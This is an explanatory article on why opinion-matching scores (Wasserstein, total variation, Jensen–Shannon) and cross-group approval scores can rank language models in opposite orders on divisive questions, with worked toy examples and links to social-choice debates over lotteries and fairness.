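# Why opinion-matching and cross-group approval scores can rank language models in opposite orders

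## What the two kinds of score measure

Researchers use two kinds of score to compare language models' answers with public opinion on questions that divide people, such as whether abortion should be legal or how strictly the state should control guns. An opinion-matching score rises as the spread of a model's answers gets closer to the spread of opinion in a human population. A cross-group approval score is high only when people on each opposing side approve of the model's answers. Both could be taken as measures of how fairly a model treats a divided public, but they can rank the same models in opposite orders on such questions because the first uses people's own opinions and the second uses their reactions to the model's answers.

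### From a survey question to a distribution

Opinion matching starts from an opinion distribution, the share of a population (or of a model's answers) that falls on each option of a question. For people, this distribution comes from a poll. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a survey panel that Pew Research runs in the United States. Each respondent picks one option per question, and the distribution is the weighted share of respondents who picked each option. The weights correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. The same calculation for only Democrats, or only people aged 65 and older, gives that group's distribution. The dataset covers 60 such groups.

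A model has no respondents to count, so Santurkar and colleagues took its distribution from token probabilities. Models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. The researchers gave each model the question with lettered options and recorded the probabilities of the letters.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 40% to A, 20% to B, 10% each to C and D, 5% to the option of refusing, and 15% to tokens that match no option. The method drops the last two and rescales the rest to total 100%, which gives 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Refusal has no natural place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all", so the method reports it separately, here as 5 out of 85, or about 6%.

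The alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, which needs no access to probabilities. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes doing this with five runs, taking one answer from each, so the shares can only vary in steps of 20%. The runs also used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At 1, the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and lower values favour the likeliest. A model with a 70–30 split in its probabilities would answer about 77–23 at a temperature of 0.7, and 99–1 at 0.2.

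The choice of method seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated World Values Survey answers for people in 59 countries and found that letter probabilities agreed closely with distributions from generated text. But *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which had models choose travel destinations from some 300 airports, reports that repeated sampling concentrated on very few choices, even at a temperature of 1. The results were therefore far from the distributions the models gave when asked for one directly. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that letter probabilities, too, are usually much sharper than human opinion, with most of the probability on a few answers. A ranking of models by opinion matching is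 therefore meaningful only if the tester obtained every model's distribution in the same way.

### Scoring the match

With two distributions in hand, one needs a distance between them. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability along an ordered scale that turns one distribution into the other. They number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that moving 10% of the probability by one option costs 0.1 and moving it by three options costs 0.3. The score is then the average, over all questions, of

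1 − W/(N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance on a question and N the number of options, leaving out refusal. The largest possible distance on a scale of N options is N − 1 (everybody at one end, the model at the other), so the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means a perfect match.

Here is a made-up question about trust in some institution, with two models that both depart from the public:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
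|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Model P | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Model Q | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Turning the public's distribution into Model P's requires moving 30% of the probability one step, from "A great deal" to "A fair amount", so W is 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9. For Model Q, the same 30% moves three steps, to "Not at all", so W is 0.9 and the score is 0.7. If a second question had two options, the public split 60–40, and Model P always chose the more popular option, W would be 0.4 and the score 0.6. Model P's average over both questions would then be 0.75.

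Total variation distance, a more familiar measure, is the share of probability that two distributions place differently, regardless of how far apart the options are. It is 0.3 for both models in the table, so it does not distinguish between them. Santurkar and colleagues give this insensitivity to distance as their reason for avoiding it. In their example, every person answers "A great deal", while one model always answers "A fair amount" and another always answers "Not at all". The two models are equally wrong by total variation, but their Wasserstein scores are 0.67 and 0, respectively. With only two options, the measures coincide because the options are just one step apart.

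A score that gives credit for near misses favors answers in the middle of a scale, because the middle is never very far from anyone's answer. This matters a good deal for questions that divide the public. On a five-point scale, a model that always gives the midpoint cannot score below 0.5, whatever the public thinks. Hedges also count as middle positions, because when a survey ends its list with "Neither good nor bad", the method places that option at the average of the others.

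Other researchers keep the general idea but change the distance measure. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests drawn from behavioural science, also compares models with people by Wasserstein distance. Jian and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like total variation, ignores the order of the options. Two opinion-matching scores can therefore disagree with each other, even before approval is considered. The ranking within OpinionQA looks fairly stable. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options or reworded the instructions, the scores changed a little but the models stayed in the same order.

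However, they present the dataset and its metrics as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that reproduced human opinion perfectly would also reproduce human prejudice. Nor can a model match everyone. Where Democrats and Republicans disagree about guns, no single distribution of answers fits both, and a perfect match to the whole country is a poor match to each party. It was also an open question, they wrote, whether a match on multiple-choice answers carries over to the paragraphs that people actually read from a chatbot.

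Opinion-matching scores reflect an ideal called distributional pluralism. In *Position*, a proposed roadmap for AI systems that serve people with differing values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for any given prompt, the model is as likely to give each response as that population is. This property suits some uses very well. Someone testing a survey on simulated respondents needs it, for example, and could not use a model that always gave the most sensible answer.

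The case is weaker for a general assistant, and Sorensen and colleagues list several of the difficulties themselves. Somebody has to choose the population, and it is not obvious whose opinions a chatbot with users all over the world should mirror. A model that matches opinions will often express common ones even when they are harmful, unless a separate rule screens them out. For many open-ended requests, nobody has data on how often people would give each response. Random variation in answers is also a nuisance when a developer needs tight control over what a model does.

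### Approval across camps

Cross-group approval comes from a different line of work, on how online platforms decide what to show people. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) argued that platforms that rank posts by engagement (clicks, replies, time spent) end up rewarding divisive material, because division holds attention. It proposed instead to reward content that "leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences", and called this bridging. The report grew out of a February 2022 Belfer Center blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* One of the report's illustrations has a green party, a blue party and four posts. Only one post was actively liked by members of both parties, and bridging ranks it first, even for a green reader and even though no green member wrote it.

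Ovadya named, and made a general case for, a practice that a few systems already used. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) write in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* that YourView, an Australian policy forum, ranked this way in 2012. They summarize the practice as "diverse approval", which means ranking items by how far people who would normally disagree all approve of them.

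A cross-group approval score combines an answer's approval rates in different camps, where a camp is the people who take one side of a question. If 40 of the 50 people in a camp approve of an answer, its approval rate in that camp is 80%. Two discussion platforms combine these rates into one number in different ways.

Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, scores a response by its lowest agreement rate in any group. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) defines the score this way and compares it to the rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of judging an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare, applied to groups instead of individuals. In one of the paper's trials, 78% of the US public supported guidelines on how AI assistants should handle questions about vaccines. Support was 87% among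 Democrats and 72% among Republicans, the lowest figure for any group, so the score was 72%.

Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan used when working out rules for Uber, multiplies the rates instead. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) call the product "group-aware consensus" in *Polis* and say it helps guard against a tyranny of the majority. The rates are slightly cautious estimates because the formula adds one to the number of people who agreed and two to the number who voted. For example, 8 out of 10 becomes 9 out of 12, or 75%, and a group that has not voted yet counts as 50%.

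Both rules give a low score to an answer that one camp flatly rejects, however popular it is elsewhere, but they can still rank answers differently. Suppose there are two camps of equal size. The first answer gets 80% approval in one camp and 40% in the other, while the second gets 55% in both. The second answer ranks higher if the score is the lowest approval rate, 55% to 40%, but the first ranks narrowly higher if the score is the product of the two rates, 0.32 to 0.30.

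The two rules differ more when the groups are unequal in size. *The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, gives the example of a statement that 60% of all voters approve, where the two groups make up 70% and 30% of the voters. The lower of the two groups' approval rates is highest when 60% of each group approves. The product of the two rates is highest when everyone in the small group approves and only 43% of the large group does, because the product peaks when the groups supply equal numbers of approvers. It is then 0.43, compared with 0.36 when both groups approve at 60%. So "approval on both sides" doesn't fully specify a score, and whether one model beats another on it may depend on the rule.

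A cross-group approval score may also depend on how the groups are defined. Remesh usually uses groups that the organisers name beforehand, such as age bands or parties to a conflict, whereas Polis forms groups by clustering participants who vote alike. Blair and colleagues object to both practices because any single division of the participants can miss other lines of disagreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the more basic worry that statements can count as bridging, and pass for representative of a whole group, when they plainly are not.

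These formulas were made for statements that people post, but they carry over to a language model easily enough. Show the model's answer to people in each camp, ask whether they approve, and combine the rates. (A model whose answer changes from run to run needs one more decision, about whether to average over the answers before or after combining the camps.)

### Three simple models

Idealised models are useful here because, unlike real models, their behaviour is known exactly. Suppose 60% of a population wants a measure and 40% opposes it. A matching model gives each camp's answer as often as that camp occurs in the population, so if asked a hundred times, it answers in favour about sixty times and against about forty. A one-sided model always gives the same camp's answer. A consensus model always gives the answer most acceptable to all camps, which might be to adopt the measure with conditions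 and might be nobody's first choice.

Real language models can come close to giving one fixed answer. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained further on human feedback, put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most OpinionQA questions.

By construction, the matching model scores a perfect 1 on opinion matching, and no single answer scores higher on approval than the consensus model's, at least under the lowest-rate rule. The remaining questions are how each model scores on the other's test and how the one-sided model scores on both.

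### A chosen position and a reaction

A poll records the one position each person picks for themselves, so the shares add up to 100%. An approval vote records a person's reaction to an answer, which may not be the one they would have chosen. One person can approve of several answers or none, so approval rates for different answers need not add up to any fixed total. Unlike a poll of first choices, an approval vote reflects tolerance, meaning how far an answer can be from a person's own position and still win their approval.

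Suppose two towns are debating cars in the centre. In each, 60% of residents choose a full ban, 40% choose no restrictions, and nobody chooses a ban at weekends only. The opinion distributions are identical, so any given model gets the same opinion-matching score in both towns. But everyone in the first town could accept a weekend ban, while both camps in the second would reject it, so the answer "ban cars at weekends" has an approval rate of 100% in each camp of the first town and zero in each camp of the second. Approval rates, in turn, don't show how many people prefer each option. If everyone approved of the weekend ban, the rate would be 100% in each camp whether the town was split 60–40 or 90–10 on its first choice.

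Something like the first town does occur, even under very hard conditions. In 2024, Konya and colleagues worked with more than a hundred Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, including people from the West Bank and Gaza, who wrote statements and voted on one another's. A language model then merged the statements with the broadest support into new ones, which human experts reviewed before the final vote. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with each new statement, even though none of them had written it in that form.

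## Two equal camps at opposite ends of a scale

The reversal is easiest to see on a question with five answers, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 5 ("strongly disagree"), where half the people answer 1 and the other half answer 5. The matching model then answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time, the consensus model always answers 3, and the one-sided model always answers 1. Their results on three measures of opinion matching, and on approval under three assumptions about tolerance, are as follows:

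| | Matching model | Consensus model (always 3) | One-sided model (always 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein score (higher is closer) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variation distance (lower is closer) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is closer) | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Approval, if people accept answers within two steps | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Approval, if it falls evenly with distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
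| Approval, if people accept answers within one step | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The matching model beats the consensus model on all three matching measures. Their order reverses on approval, but only if people will accept an answer two steps away. The one-sided model's place in the matching order depends on which distance measure the tester picks.

### Telling a centrist from a partisan

Changing the public's distribution of answers to match the consensus model's means moving everyone two steps, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 × 2 = 2. Matching the one-sided model's distribution means moving half the people four steps, so the distance is also 0.5 × 4 = 2. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, so both models score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

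A model that always gives the same answer gets the same score whichever answer it gives, not only when that answer is 3 or 1. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models with people on a ten-point scale, uses a formula that shows why. At each gap between neighbouring options, the formula compares the share of people who answered below the gap with the share of the model's answers below it. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the differences between these shares. In this example, half the people answered below every gap. A model that always gives the same answer has either 0% or 100% of its answers below any gap, so it is off by 0.5 at all four. No model can be off by more, so 0.5 is the worst possible score with this public.

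A ranking by Wasserstein score alone therefore can't distinguish a model that always takes one camp's side from a model that never takes either side. Researchers still rank models this way. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* put GPT-5 first on World Values Survey questions, with an average score of 0.862. On questions where the public splits into two distant camps, a score like that doesn't show whether a model lost points by staying in the center or by siding with one camp.

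Total variation distance does separate the two models. The consensus model puts all its probability on an answer that nobody in the public gives, so its distance is 1, the maximum. Half the public gives the one-sided model's answer, so that model misplaces only half its probability and its distance is 0.5.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. If p and q are the shares that the public and the model give to an option, and m is the average of p and q, the divergence is

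½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where the sums run over the options and a share of zero adds nothing. For the one-sided model, m is 0.75 at answer 1 and 0.25 at answer 5. The first sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21. The second is log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42, and the average of the two is 0.31.

Suppose somebody tosses a coin and then draws one answer, from the public on heads and from the model on tails. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the answer gives about the toss. With the consensus model, a 3 always means tails and anything else means heads, so one answer reveals the toss and the divergence is 1. With the one-sided model, a 5 must have come from the public, but a 1 is only twice as likely to have come from the model as from the public.

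(Some care is needed when comparing published figures. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* uses natural logarithms in most of its tables, which lowers the maximum to 0.69, and in some it reports the square root, known as the Jensen–Shannon distance. Taking the root can't change the order of models on a single question, but it can change the order of their averages. If Model A has divergences of 0 and 0.36 on two questions and Model B has 0.16 on both, B is closer on average, by 0.16 to 0.18. After taking roots, A is closer, by 0.3 to 0.4.)

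Other measures penalize the consensus model even more. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses the chi-square divergence alongside Jensen–Shannon. The chi-square divergence squares the difference between two distributions at each option, divides it by the reference distribution's share, and adds up the results. With the public as the reference, the one-sided model scores 1, while the consensus model's score is infinite because nobody in the public answered 3.

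The disagreement between these measures comes down to what a long move costs compared with a short one. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that total variation is the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which moving probability between any two options costs the same. More generally, if moving it by d steps costs c(d), the consensus model's distance from the public is c(2) and the one-sided model's is half of c(4):

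- With a flat cost, as in total variation, the distances are 1 and 0.5, and the centrist is last.
- With a cost proportional to the number of steps, they are 2 and 2.
- With a cost equal to the square of the number of steps, they are 4 and 8, and the partisan is last.

The tie in the Wasserstein scores is therefore a knife-edge result that depends on four steps costing exactly twice as much as two.

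None of these costs is obviously right. With a flat cost, a model that answers 2 half the time and 4 half the time gets no credit for reproducing the split, because its total variation distance is 1, the same as for a model that always answers 3. The Wasserstein score gives the first model 0.75 and the second 0.5. But counting steps makes sense only if the options have an order. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, estimate that only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA have a clear order. One question asks what is better for a woman who wants a top executive job: having children early, waiting until she is established, or having none. The dataset codes these as 1, 2 and 3, as if waiting were halfway between the other two.

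Merzlyakova and colleagues studied 158 questions related to gender, at least 84 of which offer two opposed answers and a neutral one such as "No difference". If the public splits evenly between "Men are better" and "Women are better", treating the neutral answer as a middle position gives a model that always answers "No difference" the same Wasserstein score as one that always favours men.

### Real models under several distances

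Merzlyakova and colleagues also scored three small open models on these questions by Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distance. The order changed a lot between the two measures in one of their three formats. In that format, the models answered in free text and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. By Wasserstein distance, Mistral 7B came closest to the American public at 0.249, followed by Gemma 12B at 0.271 and Llama 8B at 0.272. By Jensen–Shannon distance, Llama moved from last to first at 0.475, ahead of Mistral at 0.508 and Gemma at 0.548.

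In the multiple-choice format, Mistral ranked first by Wasserstein distance and nearly tied with Llama by Jensen–Shannon distance, while Gemma came last on both. Refusals may explain a little of the difference between the two distances, because the researchers counted them as an answer option for Jensen–Shannon but not for Wasserstein, and Llama refused least often (1.6% of its replies, against 5.1% for Mistral and 6.1% for Gemma). When the models rated their agreement with each option as a separate statement, both distances gave the same order.

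The question format made at least as much difference as the distance measure. Gemma was the worst match on multiple-choice questions and the best on agreement ratings, by either measure. Part of this reversal probably comes from the method, because the researchers converted each statement's average rating into a share, and averaging smooths out extreme answers.

The changes were smaller in *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which had six open models answer 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, again in free text, and scored them by total variation and by Wasserstein distance. Only the models in second and third place swapped. However, a reference that spread its answers evenly over the four options would have come third among the seven by total variation but fifth by Wasserstein distance. An even spread always puts some probability at the far end of the scale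 from where most people are, and only Wasserstein distance penalizes misplaced probability more the farther away it is.

Two measures that both ignore the order of the options agree more closely, as expected. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers and choices, reports total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence for eight models and finds a correlation of 0.92 between the two measures. GPT-4.1 ranked third by total variation and fifth by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the models in third to fifth place had nearly equal scores on both.

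*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) lists figures that seem to show a much larger disagreement. For Llama 3.2 in Taiwan, it gives a Wasserstein score of 0.95, close to perfect, and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.88, close to the worst possible. The two figures can't both describe the same questions if the answer scale is short. The divergence never exceeds the total variation distance, so at least 88% of the probability would have to move at least one step to make the distributions match, and on a five-point scale that limits the Wasserstein score to at most 0.78. Most likely, the score comes from general questions and the divergence from questions about religion, which the models matched less well.

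All these measures treat each question separately. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also tested whether a model's answers to different questions go together the way people's do. The set-ups that best matched the public on individual questions were often the worst at matching how people's answers go together. A model could reproduce the 50–50 split on every question and still combine the answers in ways that hardly any person does.

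### How much tolerance the reversal needs

Each approval figure in the first table is the lower of two averages, one for each camp, taken over all of a model's answers. Under two-step tolerance, people at 1 and people at 5 all accept an answer of 3, so the consensus model scores 1. The matching model gives each camp's own answer half the time, and each camp rejects the other's answer, so both averages are 0.5. (Taking the lower camp's approval for each answer and then averaging would give 0.) One camp accepts all of the one-sided model's answers and the other accepts none, so that model scores 0.

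The general condition is simple to derive. Let a(d) be the share of people who approve of an answer d steps from their own position. Everyone is two steps from the midpoint, so the consensus model's approval is a(2) in each camp. The matching model gives each person's own answer half the time and the opposite answer, four steps away, the other half. Its approval in each camp is therefore the average of a(0) and a(4), and the consensus model wins if

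a(2) > ½ [a(0) + a(4)]

In words, the approval rate for a midpoint answer must be higher than the average of the approval rates for one's own answer and the opposite answer. For each model, the two camps' approval rates are equal, so it makes no difference here whether the score is the lowest rate or the product of the rates.

If approval falls evenly from 1 for one's own answer to 0 for the opposite one, it is 0.5 at the midpoint and the models tie. The consensus model wins if approval falls slowly near a person's position and quickly farther away. It loses if approval drops sharply at once. For example, if approval halves with every step, it is 0.25 at the midpoint, while the matching model averages 0.53. One-step tolerance is a more extreme case, in which nobody approves of the consensus model's answer. The reversal then disappears because the matching model is ahead on both kinds of score.

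The same comparison separated the centrist from the partisan earlier. If c(d) is the approval lost by moving d steps from a person's position, the condition is that c(2) is less than half of c(4). So if a tester believed that approval stays fairly high at the midpoint, and used the loss of approval as the distance in a matching score, the consensus model would score closer to the public than the one-sided model. Total variation assumes the opposite, because it treats all moves as equally large. But the matching model matches the public perfectly under any distance, so no choice of distance can remove the reversal between it and the consensus model.

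People in a camp will differ in tolerance. If everybody approves of their own camp's answer and nobody approves of the opposite one, the condition requires more than half of each camp to accept the midpoint. If 10% of each camp also approve of the opposite answer, the threshold rises to 55%.

The consensus model can lose even when most of one camp accepts the midpoint. Suppose 80% of one camp accept it but only 30% of the other do, and again nobody accepts the opposite camp's answer. The consensus model then scores 0.3 under the lowest-rate rule, against 0.5 for the matching model. Under the product rule it loses narrowly, 0.24 to 0.25.

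The reversal also extends to models between the two extremes. A model that answers 3 with probability c and splits the rest of its answers evenly between 1 and 5 has a Wasserstein score of 1 − c/2 and, under two-step tolerance, an approval score of 0.5 + c/2. Raising c from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the Wasserstein score from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises approval from 0.6 to 0.7. The two scores therefore rank any set of such models in exactly opposite orders. With one-step tolerance, approval is (1 − c)/2, which also falls as c rises, so the two orders are the same.

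Measuring tolerance only by counting steps on the scale simplifies it considerably. An answer of 3 might represent a real compromise, such as allowing something only in certain circumstances, or it might just mean "neither agree nor disagree". Someone who would accept the compromise could well see "neither agree nor disagree" as a dodge. Measuring people's approval is the only way to tell whether the condition holds for chatbots' answers.

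### A public with a peak in the middle

Most publics are less divided than this one. Suppose instead that 10% answer 1, 20% answer 2, 40% answer 3, 20% answer 4 and 10% answer 5. The people who answer 1 or 2 make up one camp, and those who answer 4 or 5 make up the other. The matching model now gives all five answers in these proportions, and the other two models stay the same.

| | Matching model | Consensus model (always 3) | One-sided model (always 1) |
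|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein score | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Approval, two-step tolerance | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| Approval, even fall with distance | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Approval, one-step tolerance | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0 |

The consensus model scores higher on matching because 40% of the public now give its answer and another 40% are one step away. The matching model scores higher on approval because it seldom gives an answer that a camp finds unacceptable. Under two-step tolerance, people at 1 accept answers 1 to 3, which are 70% of its output, and people at 2 accept answers 1 to 4, which are 90%. There are twice as many people at 2 as at 1, so the camp's average is 83%.

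The gap between these two models has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2 on the Wasserstein score and from 0.5 to 0.17 on two-step approval. With a modest number of questions or raters, noise could easily obscure differences of this size. The partisan is now the worst match under all three distances, so the choice of distance also matters less.

The reversal is smaller but harder to remove. One-step tolerance removed it when the camps stood at the two ends, but doesn't now, because two thirds of each camp are right next to the midpoint. An even fall in approval, which previously produced a tie between the models, doesn't remove it either. The people at 3 are the largest group, but they don't affect the approval figures because they belong to neither camp.

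### How often survey questions have two peaks

Questions that divide the public as sharply as the first example seem to be very rare. In *What polarizes citizens?*, Teney, Pietrantuono and Wolfram (2024) analysed 817 questions about political attitudes, all with five-point scales, that the German polling company Civey put to its online panel in 2022. They measured division with an agreement index that is 1 if everyone gives the same answer, 0 if the answers spread evenly over the scale, and −1 if half the people are at each end. The first example scores −1, and the public with a peak in the middle scores 0.35.

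Only about 20% of the questions scored below 0, and the lowest score was −0.55. Teney and colleagues describe even these questions as at most moderately polarized.

Moderate polarization on this index can still produce a large reversal. Many distributions score near −0.55, including one with 37%, 8%, 10%, 8% and 37% of the public at points 1 to 5, which scores −0.56. For this distribution, the consensus model has a Wasserstein score of 0.59 and the matching model has a score of 1. With camps at 1–2 and 4–5 and a two-step tolerance, approval is 1 for the consensus model and 0.56 for the matching model. These figures are much closer to those for the fully divided public than to those for the public with a central peak.

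A tester's choice of questions can make the reversal common or rare. In the German data, questions about the environment, Europe and health divided people most, while those about gender, education, research and infrastructure divided them least. Questions were more divisive if they mentioned a cost to individuals, such as paying more for renewable electricity, or covered subjects that had been in the news. Highly abstract questions were less divisive, perhaps because people agree more readily on goals than on how to reach them. People also agreed more on cultural questions than on others, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Questions in large international surveys tend to be about general principles, so sharply divided publics will probably be rarer in tests based on those surveys than in tests about concrete policies.

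Members of the Civey panel signed up through partner websites, including newspapers, so they aren't a random sample, though the company weights their answers by age, sex, past vote and other factors. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also took up an unusual share of that year's questions. Still, Teney and colleagues note that earlier European studies, mostly based on the standard international surveys, also found little sign of publics splitting towards opposite ends.

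Evidence for the United States is less direct. The distances that Grief-Albert and colleagues report allow a rough check on their 59 economic questions. The American public's answers were on average 0.25 from an even spread over the four options, measured by total variation. If half the public had been at each end on every question, that figure would have been 0.5. The average question therefore fell short of a complete split, but an average can't show how many questions had two peaks. Data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, show groups of like-minded citizens moving apart between 1988 and 2024, mainly from 2008 to 2020. But those groups reflect answers to many questions, and they can move apart because people's opinions on different issues line up more consistently, even if no single question splits the country into two distant halves.

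## A model that gives each side's answer at random

With two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale and two-step tolerance, each of the matching model's replies gets 100% approval from one camp and none from the other. The model's approval score of 0.5 averages these two rates, so it doesn't match either camp's approval of any reply.

### The order of the two operations

The 0.5 can be called an average-first score, because the tester averages each camp's approval over all the answers and then takes the lower average. For a lowest-first score, the tester takes the lower of the two camps' approvals for each answer and then averages these, which gives 0. The two scores are equal for the consensus model because it always gives the same answer.

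| Tolerance | Consensus model, either order | Matching model, average-first | Matching model, lowest-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 1 | 0.5 (reversal) | 0 (reversal) |
| Even fall with distance | 0.5 | 0.5 (tie) | 0 (reversal) |
| One step | 0 | 0.5 (no reversal) | 0 (tie) |

"Reversal" means that the consensus model has the higher approval score even though it matches public opinion less well. Average-first scores produce a reversal under the condition derived earlier. Lowest-first scores produce one if people approve of the midpoint more often than of the opposite answer, which is likely for almost any public. Multiplying the camps' approval rates instead of taking the lower one produces the same pattern of reversals and ties.

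A model's lowest-first score can't be higher than its average-first score. The lower rate for each answer is at most the rate in either camp, so the average of the lower rates can't exceed either camp's average. The gap between the two scores measures how much a model's approval depends on pleasing different camps with different answers. The gap is smaller for the public with a peak in the middle, because 40% of the matching model's answers are at the midpoint, which both camps accept. Under two-step tolerance, that model scores 0.83 average-first and 0.67 lowest-first.

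### Fairness before and after the draw

Economists have argued about the same choice since the 1960s, but for individuals' wellbeing rather than camps' approval. The argument began with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks risky options by expected utility, that society does the same, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He showed that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

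Diamond (1967) objected to Harsanyi's assumptions in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, using an example that Epstein and Segal (1992) describe in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin for it. If society doesn't mind which of them gets the good, Harsanyi's assumptions make the coin toss no better than giving it to A, because the independence axiom of expected utility theory implies that a lottery between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. Many people would still prefer the coin toss because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

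Giving the good to A corresponds to the one-sided model, and tossing a coin corresponds to the matching model. The average-first score ranks the matching model higher, 0.5 to 0, as Diamond's view would. The lowest-first score is 0 for both models. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* finds the same gap in five leading theories of how people value fairness, which assign no value to an equal chance if one applies them to outcomes and then takes expected values.

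The order of operations wouldn't matter if the score were a sum. *Assessing risky social situations* notes that the sum of people's expected utilities equals the expected sum of their utilities. Myerson (1981) proved a related result in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*: a Pareto-efficient rule that meets a linearity condition on the timing of the evaluation must be utilitarian. But a sum doesn't work as a cross-group approval score, because the two camps' approval rates add up to 1 for both the matching model and the one-sided model, even though one camp rejects everything the one-sided model says.

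Each order of operations therefore violates one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Average-first scores violate the independence axiom. Lowest-first scores satisfy it, but they can rank a model above one that both camps prefer, which seems worse. For example, if approval halves with every step, both camps approve of the matching model more than the consensus model (0.53 to 0.25), but its lowest-first score is lower (0.06 to 0.25). *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* describes two parties in a mayoral race that would object to such a ranking, since they might agree to a fifty-fifty lottery between Smith and Jones rather than let Brown win.

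Harsanyi rejected the idea that lotteries make a decision fairer. In a 1975 reply that Epstein and Segal discuss, he argued that accidents of birth and life history already distribute advantages at random, and asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Another objection is that if tossing a coin is fairer than giving the good to A, then after A wins, a second toss would again be fairer than giving it to A, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that A and B no longer have equal claims after a fair toss, so there is no reason to toss again.

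This second objection arises in practice when chatbots let users request another reply. A user who keeps asking the matching model until it gives an answer they agree with needs two tries on average. If everyone does this, each side ends up with its own view.

Epstein and Segal also showed that, under some further conditions, a preference for the coin toss implies that social welfare must be a quadratic function of individual utilities. In one of their examples, it is the product of two people's utilities, the same formula that Polis applies to groups' approval rates. The product of the averages is 0.25 for the matching model and 0 for the one-sided model, so the toss scores higher here too.

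People's judgements of fairness seem to depend on whether they are asked before or after a random draw. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which subjects most often chose the option that gave fair chances before the draw, then switched to the one that gave a fair outcome after it. Further tests suggested that the most common attitude to fairness was nevertheless consistent over time. Raters might similarly accept a policy of random answers and then object to the answer they get.

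A compromise between the two orders is also possible. *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* shows that, under a few assumptions, an evaluation should lie strictly between the two, and *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997) describes a family of measures that includes their average. Weighting the two orders equally would give the matching model an approval score of 0.25 in all three rows of the table. The consensus model would then win with two-step tolerance and with an even fall, but lose with one-step tolerance.

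### A randomly chosen person's answer

A model that draws a person at random from the public and gives that person's answer produces exactly the matching model's distribution. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship. Its main advantage is that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because a ballot counts only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome.

A developer wouldn't need a separate model for each person to run such a lottery. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that random variation in one model's choices can have the same average effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or as closely as one likes, as drawing a person and using that person's ideal model. The proof applies to models that choose between two options and assumes that people's utilities are linear in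 a fixed set of features.

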